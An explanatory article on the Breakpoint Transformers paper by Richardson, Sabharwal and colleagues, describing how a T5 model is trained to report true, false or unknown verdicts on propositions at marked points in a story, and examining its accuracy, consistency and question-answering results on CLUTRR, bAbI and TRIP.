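# Breakpoint Transformers: Ashish Sabharwal and colleagues on tracking a model's beliefs through a story

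## The question the paper asks and the work it builds on

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or complete text. With further training, it can answer questions about a story. Stories are difficult because the facts in them change, for example when people move between rooms or objects change hands, so a sentence that was true at the start may be false by the end. Researchers use the term "state tracking" for keeping an account of a situation up to date as events change it.

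In *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* (2022), Kyle Richardson, Ronen Tamari, Oren Sultan, Dafna Shahaf, Reut Tsarfaty and Ashish Sabharwal train a model whose state tracking can be checked partway through a story. A person picks a marked point in the text and enters a short sentence, such as "John has the apple", which the model labels true, false or unknown. They presented the work in Abu Dhabi in December 2022 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Three of the six worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle and three at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Tsarfaty also belonged to Bar-Ilan University. Richardson and Tamari contributed equally. Sabharwal came to language from automated reasoning, and his AI2 staff page lists probabilistic inference, combinatorial reasoning and discrete optimization as specialities.

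### Stopping a story to inspect it

In one of the paper's example stories, John moves to the kitchen, picks up an apple, and gives it to Mary. A model that answers "the kitchen" when asked "Where is the apple?" is correct. A careful reader would get there by following John into the kitchen, noting that he has the apple, and inferring that Mary must be in the same room to take it from him. But the kitchen is the only place in the story, so a model that simply names the last place in the text would give the same answer, and the answer alone wouldn't show which method the model had used.

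Richardson and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how question-answering models usually work. The model processes the story and question together as one piece of text, so its handling of the story can't be separated from its reaction to the question. Accidental patterns in the wording of questions can then raise scores. This is also wasteful, because the model has to process the story again for every new question.

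Their remedy borrows from programming. To find a fault, a programmer sets a breakpoint, a line where the program will stop, and inspects the values of the variables there. Richardson and colleagues place a marker, written [B], at chosen points in a story, typically after each sentence. Propositions, short sentences that can be true, false or unknown at a point in the story, play the role of the variables. Richardson and colleagues say they *simulate* the stop, since the model processes the whole story at once without halting. A debugger also shows the values that the program will go on to use, whereas it is harder to tell whether a model uses its verdicts on the propositions at a breakpoint when it answers a question.

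The authors give their motive in the first sentence of the introduction, where they describe understanding the behaviour of models as a consequential challenge for "model safety". Their own tests are more modest, covering family relationships, people carrying objects, and everyday mishaps such as a dropped radio.

Breakpoint Transformers calls what the model returns at a breakpoint a belief, which it defines narrowly as "an attribution of a truth value to a proposition relative to a context". The context here is the story at a given point. For instance, a model that labels "John is in the kitchen" as true right after "John went to the kitchen" has that belief. The definition includes a context because a proposition's truth value can change during the story. In the apple story, "John has the apple" is false at the first breakpoint, true at the second and false again at the third, so asking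 whether a model believes the sentence only makes sense for a particular point in the story. All the truth values that a model gives at one breakpoint make up its belief state there.

The value "unknown" means that the text doesn't settle whether a proposition is true, not that the model is unsure. Another of the paper's examples shows this: John is the brother of Susan [B], Susan's mother is Janice [B]. At the first breakpoint, the story hasn't established whether Janice is John's mother, so "unknown" is the right label and a good model should give it with confidence. After the next sentence, the right label is "true".

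The paper takes its notion of belief from *BeliefBank*, in which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) counted a system as believing a proposition if its answers were consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. They expected such a system to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question and to get the proposition's implications right. To bring a language model's answers closer to that standard, they added a memory and a constraint solver.

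The 2022 definition is less demanding, since a single verdict on a single sentence is enough. Richardson and Sabharwal kept to a thin notion a year later in *Language Models with Rationality*, which they wrote with Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023). There, a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. They and their co-authors prefer "beliefs" to "knowledge" because a model's opinions may be wrong, and they grant that one could adopt a more demanding test, with paraphrases and implications. The thin definition is therefore deliberate. It makes beliefs easy to count but leaves open how much the word should suggest.

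### Encoders, vectors and probes

The method uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Its encoder turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and then revises all the vectors over a series of layers. Each layer computes a token's new vector partly from the vectors of other tokens. By the end, the vector for "apple" depends on the sentences around it as well as on the word.

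T5, a model from Google, joins an encoder of this kind to a decoder, which produces text from the vectors. Its encoder works in both directions, so the vector for an early word can carry information from later in the text. Richardson and colleagues chose T5 because it was widely used and could also generate text. They used versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

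Nobody can tell whether the apple is in the kitchen by looking at such a vector, so researchers normally use a probe. They keep the model's weights fixed, collect its vectors, and train a small classifier to predict some fact from them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual linear form, Wh + b, where h is the vector under study, W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned offset. This produces a score for each possible label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. Probes have to be simple because a powerful classifier might work out the apple's location by itself from traces of the words, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model.

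### Beakers and game rooms

The main forerunner of the breakpoint paper is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, a 2021 probing study by Li, Nye and Andreas at MIT. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text, with no access to the world the text is about, cannot represent meaning. Li and colleagues responded to this disputed claim by testing whether such a system nonetheless builds up some account of the situation a text describes.

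They took a formal framework from linguistics in which an information state is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. If a text mentions a chest, a key and an apple, and then adds that the only thing in the chest is an old key, it becomes true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains the apple. Whether someone has eaten the apple stays unknown. Richardson and colleagues adopted the same three values.

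Li and colleagues trained two encoder-decoder models, T5 and BART, to continue texts from two small domains, Alchemy and TextWorld, and then froze their weights. Each Alchemy text states what a row of beakers contains, then gives human-written instructions to pour, mix or drain coloured liquids. TextWorld consists of transcripts from computer-generated text games in which a player moves among rooms, containers and objects. Some facts in the games remain unknown because the player has not explored everything, whereas Alchemy texts give the starting contents in full, so every proposition is either true or false.

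To test a proposition such as "the second beaker has 2 red", the researchers encoded that sentence with the same model and averaged its vectors. They also averaged the vectors of the story tokens that mention the beaker or object in question. A linear classifier then matched the two averages. For the beakers, the story vectors came only from the opening description, which states what each beaker held before anyone poured anything. The classifier had to recover the final contents from these vectors, which is possible only because the encoder's vectors for early words also depend on later text.

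Li and colleagues measured how often the probe got every proposition about a single entity right, and how often it did so for the whole situation. All figures below are percentages.

| | Beakers, per entity | Beakers, whole state | Game rooms, per entity | Game rooms, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
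| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The gap between the per-entity and whole-state scores is large, and simple arithmetic accounts for much of it. A model that is right about each of seven beakers 75% of the time, independently, will be right about all seven only 13% of the time. The per-entity scores therefore make the models look better than they are. Many beakers never change, so guessing that nothing happened already gets 63% of them right, and 75% is a fairly small improvement. The whole-state scores look worse but are in a way better evidence, because simple guesses get almost no whole states right. T5's vectors evidently carried some information about the course of events, but not a complete and reliable picture, even of scenes that Li and colleagues say most people would find very simple.

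A probe shows that the vectors contain information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore tried changing the vectors. They wrote two texts with the same opening description of the beakers, the first ending with an instruction to drain beaker 1 completely and the second with an instruction to drain beaker 2. They encoded both, then took the vectors from the first text and replaced those describing beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the second. The combined vectors didn't come from any single text. But if the vectors represent the contents of the beakers, the combination should represent a scene in which both are empty, and the decoder should stop producing instructions to pour from, drain or mix either one.

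The swap mostly worked. With the altered vectors, 57.7% of BART's continuations and 75.4% of T5's made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4% and 37.9% with the unaltered vectors of the text that drains only beaker 1. (The unaltered figures are not zero because an instruction may happen to leave beaker 2 alone.) The swap also reduced the share of continuations consistent with beaker 1 being empty, from 96.2% to 86.7% for BART and from 93.0% to 86.8% for T5. The experiment is good evidence that the vectors influence what the model writes next, but it does not settle whether a model's *mistakes* come from mistakes in its account of the situation, which Li and colleagues left open.

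These findings may not carry over to newer models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on texts about seven boxes whose contents change. Each text ended in an unfinished sentence about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of any object, whichever box the sentence was about, stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The researchers conclude that the models don't keep a running account of all the boxes, but gather the relevant information once it is clear which box the sentence is about. The two studies need not conflict, because CodeLlama processes text strictly from left to right, unlike the encoders of T5 and BART. Scale has not removed the underlying problem either,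 as *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) reported that even frontier models lose track over long sequences in which a variable's new value depends on its old one.

### Putting the information in

If a model gathers the facts only when it reaches a question, a probe in the middle of the story may find little. The model also determines where any information the probe could find is stored. Li and colleagues could read a beaker's contents almost only from the words describing that beaker, but in the game rooms the words for an unrelated object worked nearly as well as the words for the right one.

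Richardson and colleagues avoid both problems by deciding in advance where the information should be. They label propositions as true, false or unknown at each breakpoint in a story, then train the whole model, including the encoder, so that the vector at each [B] can be used to predict the correct labels. Probing trains only the classifier and leaves the encoder unchanged.

*Breakpoint Transformers* cites similar work on building structure into a network. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues train a network so that swapping chosen internal values has the effect that a simple causal model predicts. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a parallel attempt at "baking in" the state of the world during training, prompted by results suggesting that language models either fail to capture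 that state or fail to use it.

The change of method also changes what a good score means. A probe that succeeds on a frozen T5 reveals something about what ordinary training on text produced, whereas a successful breakpoint model shows that a T5 encoder can learn to represent the right verdicts at a known place, given thousands of labelled stories. We still don't know whether an off-the-shelf T5 had followed John and the apple. But the person inspecting a breakpoint model knows where to look, and can check many propositions against a story that the model has processed only once.

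## Building and training a breakpoint model

In the apple story, John moves to the kitchen [B]1, picks up an apple [B]2, and gives it to Mary [B]3. The numbers are only for the reader. The encoder receives the same token for all three markers, so only their position and the surrounding text distinguish them.

Richardson and colleagues put a marker after each sentence. A sentence in these stories usually reports one event, so the markers let someone inspect the model after each change. Tamari (2023), in *What's my model inside of?*, a doctoral thesis that includes the breakpoint work, compares the marker to the summary token that many encoders place at the start of a text. Such a token has no meaning of its own, so training can make its vector hold whatever is useful.

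### Labelling the propositions

Each breakpoint then needs labelled propositions. Labelling them by hand would be slow, since a story with 20 breakpoints and ten propositions at each needs 200 labels. Richardson and colleagues therefore chose story sets for which they could derive most labels from existing material. CLUTRR and bAbI contain computer-generated stories, CLUTRR about family relations and bAbI about people who move between rooms and pick up, drop or hand over objects. TRIP contains short human-written stories about everyday physical events, some of them impossible, such as a telephone ringing after someone has unplugged it.

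For CLUTRR, the labels come from proof trees, diagrams that show which facts lead to each conclusion. In one story, Lisa is Jerry's granddaughter [B], Derrick is Lisa's father [B], and Qiana is Derrick's wife [B]. The tree combines the last two facts into "Qiana is the mother of Lisa", so that proposition becomes true at the third breakpoint. The rule ignores stepmothers, so the label is correct only under the data set's conventions. Further rules add more propositions. Inverse relations turn the first sentence into "Jerry is the grandfather of Lisa", and mutual exclusion makes "Jerry is the grandmother of Lisa" false. Propositions that can't be proved true or false are labeled unknown. Once a proposition becomes true or false, it stays that way for the rest of the story.

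That last rule would give wrong labels for the apple story, because John has the apple at [B]2 and no longer has it at [B]3. Labels for bAbI come instead from Dyna-bAbI, a program that generates the stories and can output the facts that hold after each event. The propositions cover where people and objects are, who has what, looser descriptions of events ("John took something") and what pronouns refer to. The rules for bAbI are that an object can be in only one place and belong to only one person at a time, and that people and things stay where they are until an event moves them. The third sentence of the apple story doesn't mention the kitchen, but John is still there at [B]3 because nothing has moved him. The bAbI labels include no "unknown", so they train a model only to choose between true and false.

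Richardson and colleagues turned TRIP's existing labels for physical states into sentences. Some labels describe the situation before an event and others the situation after it, and the two can conflict, so the researchers marked the difference by tense. At the breakpoint after John closes the oven, for example, "oven was open" is true and "oven is open" is false. TRIP offers nine alternatives for an object's location, so they wrote one proposition for each and took the one with the highest score for "true".

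With automatic labelling, there is a risk that a model learns to label certain propositions correctly without using the story, because they are nearly always true. To check for this, Richardson and colleagues trained a model on the propositions alone. It always did worse than their weakest comparison model with access to the stories. For CLUTRR, they also added new names to the training stories and checked every inference rule by hand.

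### Encoding the story once

The T5 encoder processes the whole story, markers included, in a single pass. The model keeps only the vectors at the three markers. A learned linear projection maps each of these to a new vector, which the model scales to length one so that only its direction matters. The projection and the scaling both come from earlier work on representing sentences with T5.

To let information pass between breakpoints, Richardson and colleagues add one more self-attention layer on top of the encoder. It works like the encoder's own layers, but its only inputs are the breakpoint vectors. For [B]3, it computes a new vector that is a learned mixture of the vectors at [B]1, [B]2 and [B]3. The model can then use the sentence that puts John in the kitchen directly when it judges that Mary, who takes the apple from him, is there too. The old and new vectors are joined end to end,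 which preserves the original information.

Unlike a debugger, the model can use what comes after a breakpoint. T5's encoder works in both directions, so the vector at [B]1 can draw on the later sentences about the apple and Mary. Richardson and colleagues accepted this because some labels depend on later text. In their example, John has an apple and then moves to the kitchen. The move implies that he was somewhere else before, so "John is in the kitchen" is false at the first breakpoint, but only the second sentence shows this. In the story with Mary, John picks up his apple in the kitchen, so the apple was presumably there at [B]1, before the story had mentioned it.

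In the added layer, a mask hides later breakpoints, so the mixture for [B]2 can use [B]1 and [B]2 but not [B]3. This limits access to later text but doesn't remove it entirely, because T5 has already blended that text into the vectors that the layer receives.

CLUTRR requires the opposite behaviour. In the story of John, Susan and Janice, "Janice is the mother of John" is unknown after the first sentence, even though the encoder has already processed the second sentence, which settles whether it is true. Training has to teach the model to ignore the second sentence at the first marker. A correct verdict at a breakpoint therefore doesn't show that the model used only the preceding text, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the model had inferred by a given sentence. A strictly left-to-right encoder would remove this doubt, but it could only guess at labels that depend on later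 events.

### Scoring a proposition

The same T5 encoder processes each proposition separately from the story, with a special token in front of it. The resulting vector goes through the same projection and scaling as the breakpoint vectors. Because of this separation, a proposition's wording can't affect how the model represents the story, and one set of breakpoint vectors can serve any number of propositions. But the encoder produces the vector at [B]2 without access to the proposition, so that vector has to hold everything that someone might ask about that moment.

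A small classifier compares the two vectors:

score(b, p) = bᵀMc + a

Here b is the final breakpoint vector, c is the vector of proposition p, M is a table of learned weights, and a is a learned offset. The expression multiplies every number in b by every number in c, weights each product by the matching entry of M, and adds the results. The model computes a separate score for each of the three truth values, so M is three tables and a is three offsets. Li and colleagues used the same kind of classifier in their probes.

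As an invented example, suppose the classifier's scores for "John has the apple" at [B]2 are 2.0 for true, 0.5 for false and −1.0 for unknown. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, and divides each result by their sum, 9.41. The rounded probabilities are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the model's belief at this breakpoint is "true".

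The loss for one proposition is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Here the correct label is "true", so the loss is −ln 0.79, or 0.24. It would have been 1.74 if the correct label were "false" and 3.24 if it were "unknown". Training adjusts M, a, the added layer, the projection and T5 itself to reduce such losses.

### What the training rewards

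Richardson and colleagues derive this loss from logic. They treat the training data as one long statement that every label holds, for every proposition at every breakpoint of every story. They take the probability of this statement to be the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the labels' negative logarithms, which is the standard cross-entropy loss for training classifiers.

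Although the loss is derived from logic, it has no separate penalty for contradictions. If the model labels both "John has the apple" and "Mary has the apple" as true at [B]3, the loss penalizes the first label because it is wrong, but adds nothing for the contradiction. The rule that an object has one owner affects training only through the labels it helped to produce. Richardson and colleagues mention losses that penalize contradictions directly as a possible improvement.

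The full training objective adds two other losses:

L = λ₁L_prop + λ₂L_qa + λ₃L_gen

L_prop is the proposition loss, L_qa measures how well the decoder writes answers to questions such as "Where is the apple?", and L_gen covers two extra text-generation tasks. Richardson and colleagues set the weights λ by hand, with λ₁ at 1.0 and λ₂ usually at 0.1. For models meant to do well on both propositions and questions, they gave both losses a weight of 1.0. They also left out the proposition loss at first, usually for five to ten passes through the data.

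The writing exercises are meant to make each breakpoint vector hold more detail about the events near it. In event generation, the decoder receives only the vector from one marker and writes the preceding sentence, so from [B]1 it should produce "John moves to the kitchen". In abstraction, it receives the average of two markers' vectors and writes a description that fits both events. For example, it should produce "A person went to the kitchen" from "John went to the kitchen" and "Mary went to the kitchen". TRIP lacks the formal event descriptions that this exercise needs, so there the decoder writes the sentence with word classes in place of names and nouns. Both exercises adapt T5's original training, in which the model restored missing text using all the surrounding words, but here the decoder has only the breakpoint vectors to work from.

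To find out which parts matter, Richardson and colleagues removed them one at a time. On CLUTRR stories set aside for development, the full model labelled 85.5% of propositions correctly. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points without the added self-attention layer, and by about 3.4 points when either writing exercise was removed. Replacing the larger T5 with the smaller one lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On TRIP, removing either the layer or event generation lowered it by 3.4 points, while removing abstraction made almost no difference.

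These figures come from best runs, but the large drop on CLUTRR far exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the full model, which was a few tenths of a point. CLUTRR conclusions often combine facts from several sentences, which may be why a layer that connects breakpoints helps most there. Without either writing exercise, the model barely beats the multi-pass T5, which scored 81.4% on the same stories, and without the layer it falls behind. Taking vectors from one pass therefore reduces computation but doesn't account for the model's higher accuracy.

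### What the single read saves

The multi-pass model encodes the full story once for every breakpoint, with a special marker at that point. A bAbI story with 20 breakpoints therefore takes 20 passes, while the breakpoint model takes one. On a single graphics processor, training took about 63 hours for the multi-pass model and about 34 for the breakpoint model, a reduction of 46%. Richardson and colleagues report a 54% reduction, but 54% is the breakpoint model's training time as a share of the multi-pass model's.

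The saving is far from twentyfold, probably in part because both models still have to encode all the propositions, about ten per breakpoint. The difference can be larger in use, because someone with a fixed list of propositions can encode them once, keep the vectors, and compare them with every new story. A model that processed the story together with each proposition would need about 200 passes for the same 20-sentence story. Tamari says the breakpoint model predicts hundreds of propositions in one pass.

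### How densely to label

Labels are the more persistent difficulty, because the method needs them partway through each story as well as at the end. Richardson and colleagues label propositions throughout their stories and report no experiment with sparser labels. Tamari explains in a thesis that they wanted so many because the original aim was to test whether dense information about the state of the world would help a model handle new combinations of things it had seen separately. It helped only marginally.

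*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on density. The researchers trained models on transcripts of Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and interspersed print statements reveal part of the current state. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on transcripts of 64 commands and varied the frequency of the print statements from every command to every fourth. When each command swapped two values, accuracy dropped quickly as the print statements became rarer. When a command could rearrange all five values at once, the model did not learn the task.

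Siems and colleagues also trained a version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads. It learned to track full rearrangements even though the training transcripts grew to 64 commands, with a reveal only after every eighth, and it still worked on longer transcripts. A transformer of similar size, trained from scratch on the same transcripts, failed.

This result favours labelling every sentence when the model is a transformer, as T5 is. But a print statement is part of the text, so the model can work forward from the value it reveals, whereas breakpoint labels never appear in the story and only correct the model during training. Shuffling values is also harder than most of what happens in a bAbI story. John's move overwrites his old location with "kitchen", and the gift overwrites the apple's owner with "Mary". *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for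 State Tracking in Language Models* found that transformers learned sequences of overwrites well at the lengths they were trained on, but did not fully learn sequences that also contained swaps. Simple stories may therefore need fewer labels than the code study suggests.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested a form of supervision closer to breakpoints. Their models added up a series of numbers and kept only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Some models were trained on only the final result, some on the correct running total at every number, and others to write out all the running totals after the series. With division by 5 and series of up to 20 numbers, a transformer never learned the task from final results alone. It needed about 2 million examples when it had a label at every number, and about 1,700 when it wrote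 out the totals.

Labels at every step thus made the task learnable, but required more than a thousand times as much training as writing the steps out. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback: a transformer that writes down a running total can use it as input for the next one. A breakpoint model has no such feedback, since its verdict at [B]1 is never an input to its verdict at [B]2. The added layer passes vectors between breakpoints, but only once and for all of them simultaneously. Writing out the state after each sentence would provide the feedback, but generating text at every breakpoint would undo much of the saving from reading the story only once. This seems unnecessary for bAbI, where a few thousand labelled stories were enough for nearly perfect verdicts.

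## Testing the model on accuracy, consistency and the end task

Richardson and colleagues run three checks, any one of which a model can pass while failing the other two. They test whether their model labels propositions correctly, whether its labels contradict one another, and whether learning to label propositions makes it worse at its end task, such as answering questions.

### Accuracy

For CLUTRR, they trained the model on about 13,000 stories of two to five events, where each event is one stated family fact. The test set has about 1,500 stories of two to eight events, so some are longer than any training story. The bAbI set has fewer stories, 3,500 for training and 1,400 for evaluation, but each has 20 events. Both sets have about ten propositions per breakpoint.

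The main comparison is with the multi-pass T5. The weakest comparison model is a multi-pass LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The table shows the percentage of test propositions that each model labelled correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| | CLUTRR | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most frequent label | 41.6 | 65.9 |
| Multi-pass LSTM | 58.6 | 80.2 |
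| Multi-pass T5 | 81.9 | 99.1 |
| Breakpoint model | 85.2 | 98.5 |

On CLUTRR, the breakpoint model makes about 18% fewer mistakes than the multi-pass T5, and the 3.3-point gap is far larger than the variation between runs. It needs only 60% of the training stories to roughly match the accuracy of the comparison models. On bAbI, the breakpoint model trains faster but is no more accurate. It mislabels about three of the roughly 200 propositions in a story, compared with about two for the multi-pass T5.

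The control model, which was given only the wording of the propositions, always scored below the LSTM, so it labelled fewer than 58.6% of the CLUTRR propositions and fewer than 80.2% of the bAbI propositions correctly. The bAbI limit is loose, so wording could still account for much of the 98.5% score on that dataset, but not all of it.

The CLUTRR average also combines very different results for short and long stories. In the best runs, the breakpoint model labelled 95.7% of propositions correctly at the story lengths it had trained on, compared with 94.5% for the multi-pass T5. On longer stories, the breakpoint model scored 69.2% and the T5 61.7%. Most of the breakpoint model's advantage therefore came on the longer stories, where it also made most of its mistakes.

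### Consistency

To measure contradictions, Richardson and colleagues use the violation rate, ρ, which they take from earlier work on logic and neural networks:

ρ = stories in which the model breaks at least one constraint ÷ all stories

A constraint is a logical rule about the propositions of one story. The story of Lisa, Derrick and Qiana, for example, has this one:

if "Derrick is the father of Lisa" is true at [B]2, and "Qiana is the wife of Derrick" is true at [B]3, then "Qiana is the mother of Lisa" is true at [B]3

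To check it, the researchers see whether the model's three labels satisfy the rule. If the model labels the first two propositions true and the third unknown, it has broken the rule, and the whole story counts as a violation regardless of the model's other labels. If it wrongly labels the first proposition false, the rule no longer applies, so the model hasn't broken it. A model that labelled every proposition "unknown" would never break a rule of this form. A low ρ is therefore useful only if accuracy is also high.

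At familiar story lengths, the breakpoint model contradicted itself in about a quarter of stories (ρ = 25.9%), compared with about a third for the multi-pass T5 (ρ = 32.1%). Removing the added layer that connects the breakpoints raised ρ from 36.7% to 54.3% on the development stories, which include longer ones.

On the longer stories, both models contradicted themselves in nearly every one. The breakpoint model's ρ was 97.6%, slightly worse than the multi-pass T5's 96.2%, even though it labelled more propositions correctly. This may be because a constraint applies only when the model accepts its premises, so a model that correctly accepts more premises has more constraints to satisfy. But these are single best runs and the difference is only 1.4 points, so the safest conclusion is that the breakpoint model's gain in consistency disappeared on longer stories.

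Part of the trouble is the way ρ counts. A CLUTRR story has 15 constraints on average. If a model breaks each one independently with probability p, the chance of at least one violation in the story is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

With p at 2.6%, about 33% of stories would contain a violation, close to the multi-pass model's ρ at familiar lengths. With p at 20%, about 96% would. Real violations probably cluster, because one wrong label can break several constraints, and longer stories may have more than 15 constraints. Still, the calculation shows how a model that respects four constraints out of five can break at least one in almost every story. ρ also understates improvement near the top of its range. Halving p from 20% to 10% would be a large improvement, yet 79% of stories would still contain a violation. The share of individual constraints broken would have been a useful second figure.

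In the preprint, Richardson and colleagues report that their model's consistency, measured by ρ, is 7.5% higher than the baseline's. This appears to be a slip. Their model's ρ is 6.2 points higher than the baseline's at familiar lengths and 1.4 points lower on longer stories. The 7.5 is the difference in *accuracy* on longer stories, 69.2% minus 61.7%. In the next sentence, they also give accuracy figures as consistency.

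For bAbI, Sabharwal and colleagues report near-perfect consistency for all the transformer models but give no figures. Each bAbI story has 123 constraints on average, and the breakpoint model makes about three mistakes per story. If "near perfect" refers to ρ, those mistakes must be concentrated in a few stories or fall mostly on propositions that the constraints don't cover.

### Repairing contradictions afterwards

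The training loss doesn't penalize contradictions, so another option is to remove them after the model has answered. *Language Models with Rationality*, by Kassner and colleagues, does this with REFLEX, a system that leaves the language model unchanged and adds a reasoning program on top.

In one of their examples, the question is whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model answers "true" for both animals, with higher confidence for spiders. REFLEX prompts it for reasons, and it produces "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" for giraffes, and "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent" for spiders. The system then queries the model on whether each statement is true and whether the reasons imply the answer. It repeats this for the reasons behind those reasons and adds the negation of every statement. The resulting network has more than 350 nodes per question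 on average.

A constraint solver then looks for the way to remove the contradictions that incurs the lowest penalty. The more confident the model was in a verdict, the larger the penalty for reversing it. The solver can also ignore a rule, which carries its own penalty. In the example, it changes the verdict on spiders to false, which leaves the right answer.

Kassner and colleagues tested this with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured consistency as the share of rules that the verdicts satisfy, counting only rules for which the model labels every premise true. Consistency was 85.7% to 88.2% across the three sets before the change and 95.9% to 96.6% after it. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, from 79.4% to 79.9% on the first set, from 74.0% to 75.0% on the second, and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

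Because the measures differ, these consistency scores are not directly comparable with those in the breakpoint paper, which all look much worse. Under the same assumption of independence, a model that satisfies 87.0% of applicable rules would contradict itself in 88% of stories with 15 such rules. A model that satisfies 96.1% would do so in about 45%.

The flat accuracy matters more, because it shows that consistency alone guarantees little. The solver makes the model's verdicts agree, but if the model is confidently wrong, they may agree on the mistake. For instance, the model was sure that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the statement that deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water, but the solver reversed that verdict to match. When the researchers analysed 50 wrong answers by hand, about 30% involved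 false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

A breakpoint model would suit the same use of a solver, since the CLUTRR constraints are already in symbolic form. Richardson and colleagues report no such experiment. On longer stories, about three in ten labels are wrong, so a solver would often be working from errors.

### Answering questions

The third check is whether training on propositions as well as questions hurts the model's performance on the end task. Richardson and colleagues trained one model on both, then compared its answers with those of a T5 trained only on questions. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

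On CLUTRR, the breakpoint model loses almost no accuracy compared with an ordinary T5. Sabharwal and colleagues used the data set's standard split, with training stories of two or three events and test stories of up to ten. Both models answered 99.8% of questions correctly on stories of the lengths seen in training. On longer stories, the breakpoint model scored 74.8% and the T5 75.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

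The bAbI results are mixed. On ordinary test stories, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.9%. Richardson and colleagues call this a "mere 2% degradation". That fairly describes the drop in accuracy, but the share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.1%.

They also used a hard set that tests compositional generalization, which is the ability to handle new combinations of things seen separately in training. In one type of training story, people move about and the model has to work out whom "he" and "they" refer to. In another, it has to track an object, such as a football or a carton of milk, as people pick it up and put it down. The hard stories combine these tasks, so an object may change hands while its owner, referred to by a pronoun, moves around. The set has 3,000 questions, 1,000 of each of three types. The breakpoint model's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary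 T5.

That is a small gain for some 200 labels per story. Over three runs of each model, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for the ordinary T5 and 0.3 for the breakpoint model, so the gain may be real but is far from certain. Richardson and colleagues list compositional generalization among their limitations, saying it remains a significant challenge despite the richer supervision.

Sabharwal and colleagues suspect that the transformer's attention mechanism is partly responsible. Every token, including the breakpoint markers, can draw on every other token in the story, so training can easily pick up accidental patterns that fail in new combinations. They propose restricting which tokens can draw on which, but test this only with the mask in their added layer. They report no proposition accuracy for the hard bAbI stories, so it isn't clear whether the model lost track of the situation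 there or tracked it correctly and still answered wrongly.

### Explaining why a story is impossible

TRIP scores models partly on whether their reasons support their answers. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) hired people to write short stories about household events for *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, and hired others to replace one sentence in each to make the story physically impossible. The new sentence had to be plausible on its own, which ruled out sentences like "Tom ate the spoon".

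In one pair, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In the plausible version she then writes in the book, and in the other she hears the telephone ring. The model has to do three things:

1. choose the plausible story;
2. find the two sentences that conflict, here the second and the fifth;
3. give the physical states behind the conflict: the telephone has no power after the second sentence, but needs power for the fifth.

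The states cover 20 attributes, such as whether an object is wet, open or in pieces. A model gets credit on a tier only if it has also passed the tiers before it, and each score is a share of all test examples. To pass the third tier, it must name at least one relevant state in each of the two sentences, and every relevant state it names must be correct. The test set contains 153 of the data set's 675 plausible stories and 351 of its 1,472 impossible ones.

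The first tier alone is a weak test. Storks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, only to choose the plausible story, and it reached up to 97% accuracy. They also built a system around RoBERTa that had to pass through all three tiers. Rewarding this system for choosing the right story evidently encouraged shortcuts. With that reward, it supported only 0.9% of its choices on the validation stories with the correct sentences and states. Without the reward, the figure was 10.6%, and accuracy on the first tier fell by less than two points.

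Richardson and colleagues used the breakpoint verdicts only for the third tier. For the first two, the T5 decoder writes its answer as text. They state that they follow the evaluation of Storks and colleagues exactly, and later papers compare the scores directly, although the description of the metrics in Breakpoint Transformers could suggest that each score is a share of the stories that passed the previous tier.

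Their model scored 80.6%, 53.8% and 32.4% on the three tiers, against 72.9%, 19.1% and 9.1% for RoBERTa. The gains on the second and third tiers are 34.7 and 23.3 points, but Richardson and colleagues give "23-32%" in their abstract, probably because they compared each tier with the best earlier model. Storks and colleagues had also tested DeBERTa, which scored 22.2% on the second tier, and the gain over DeBERTa is 31.6 points.

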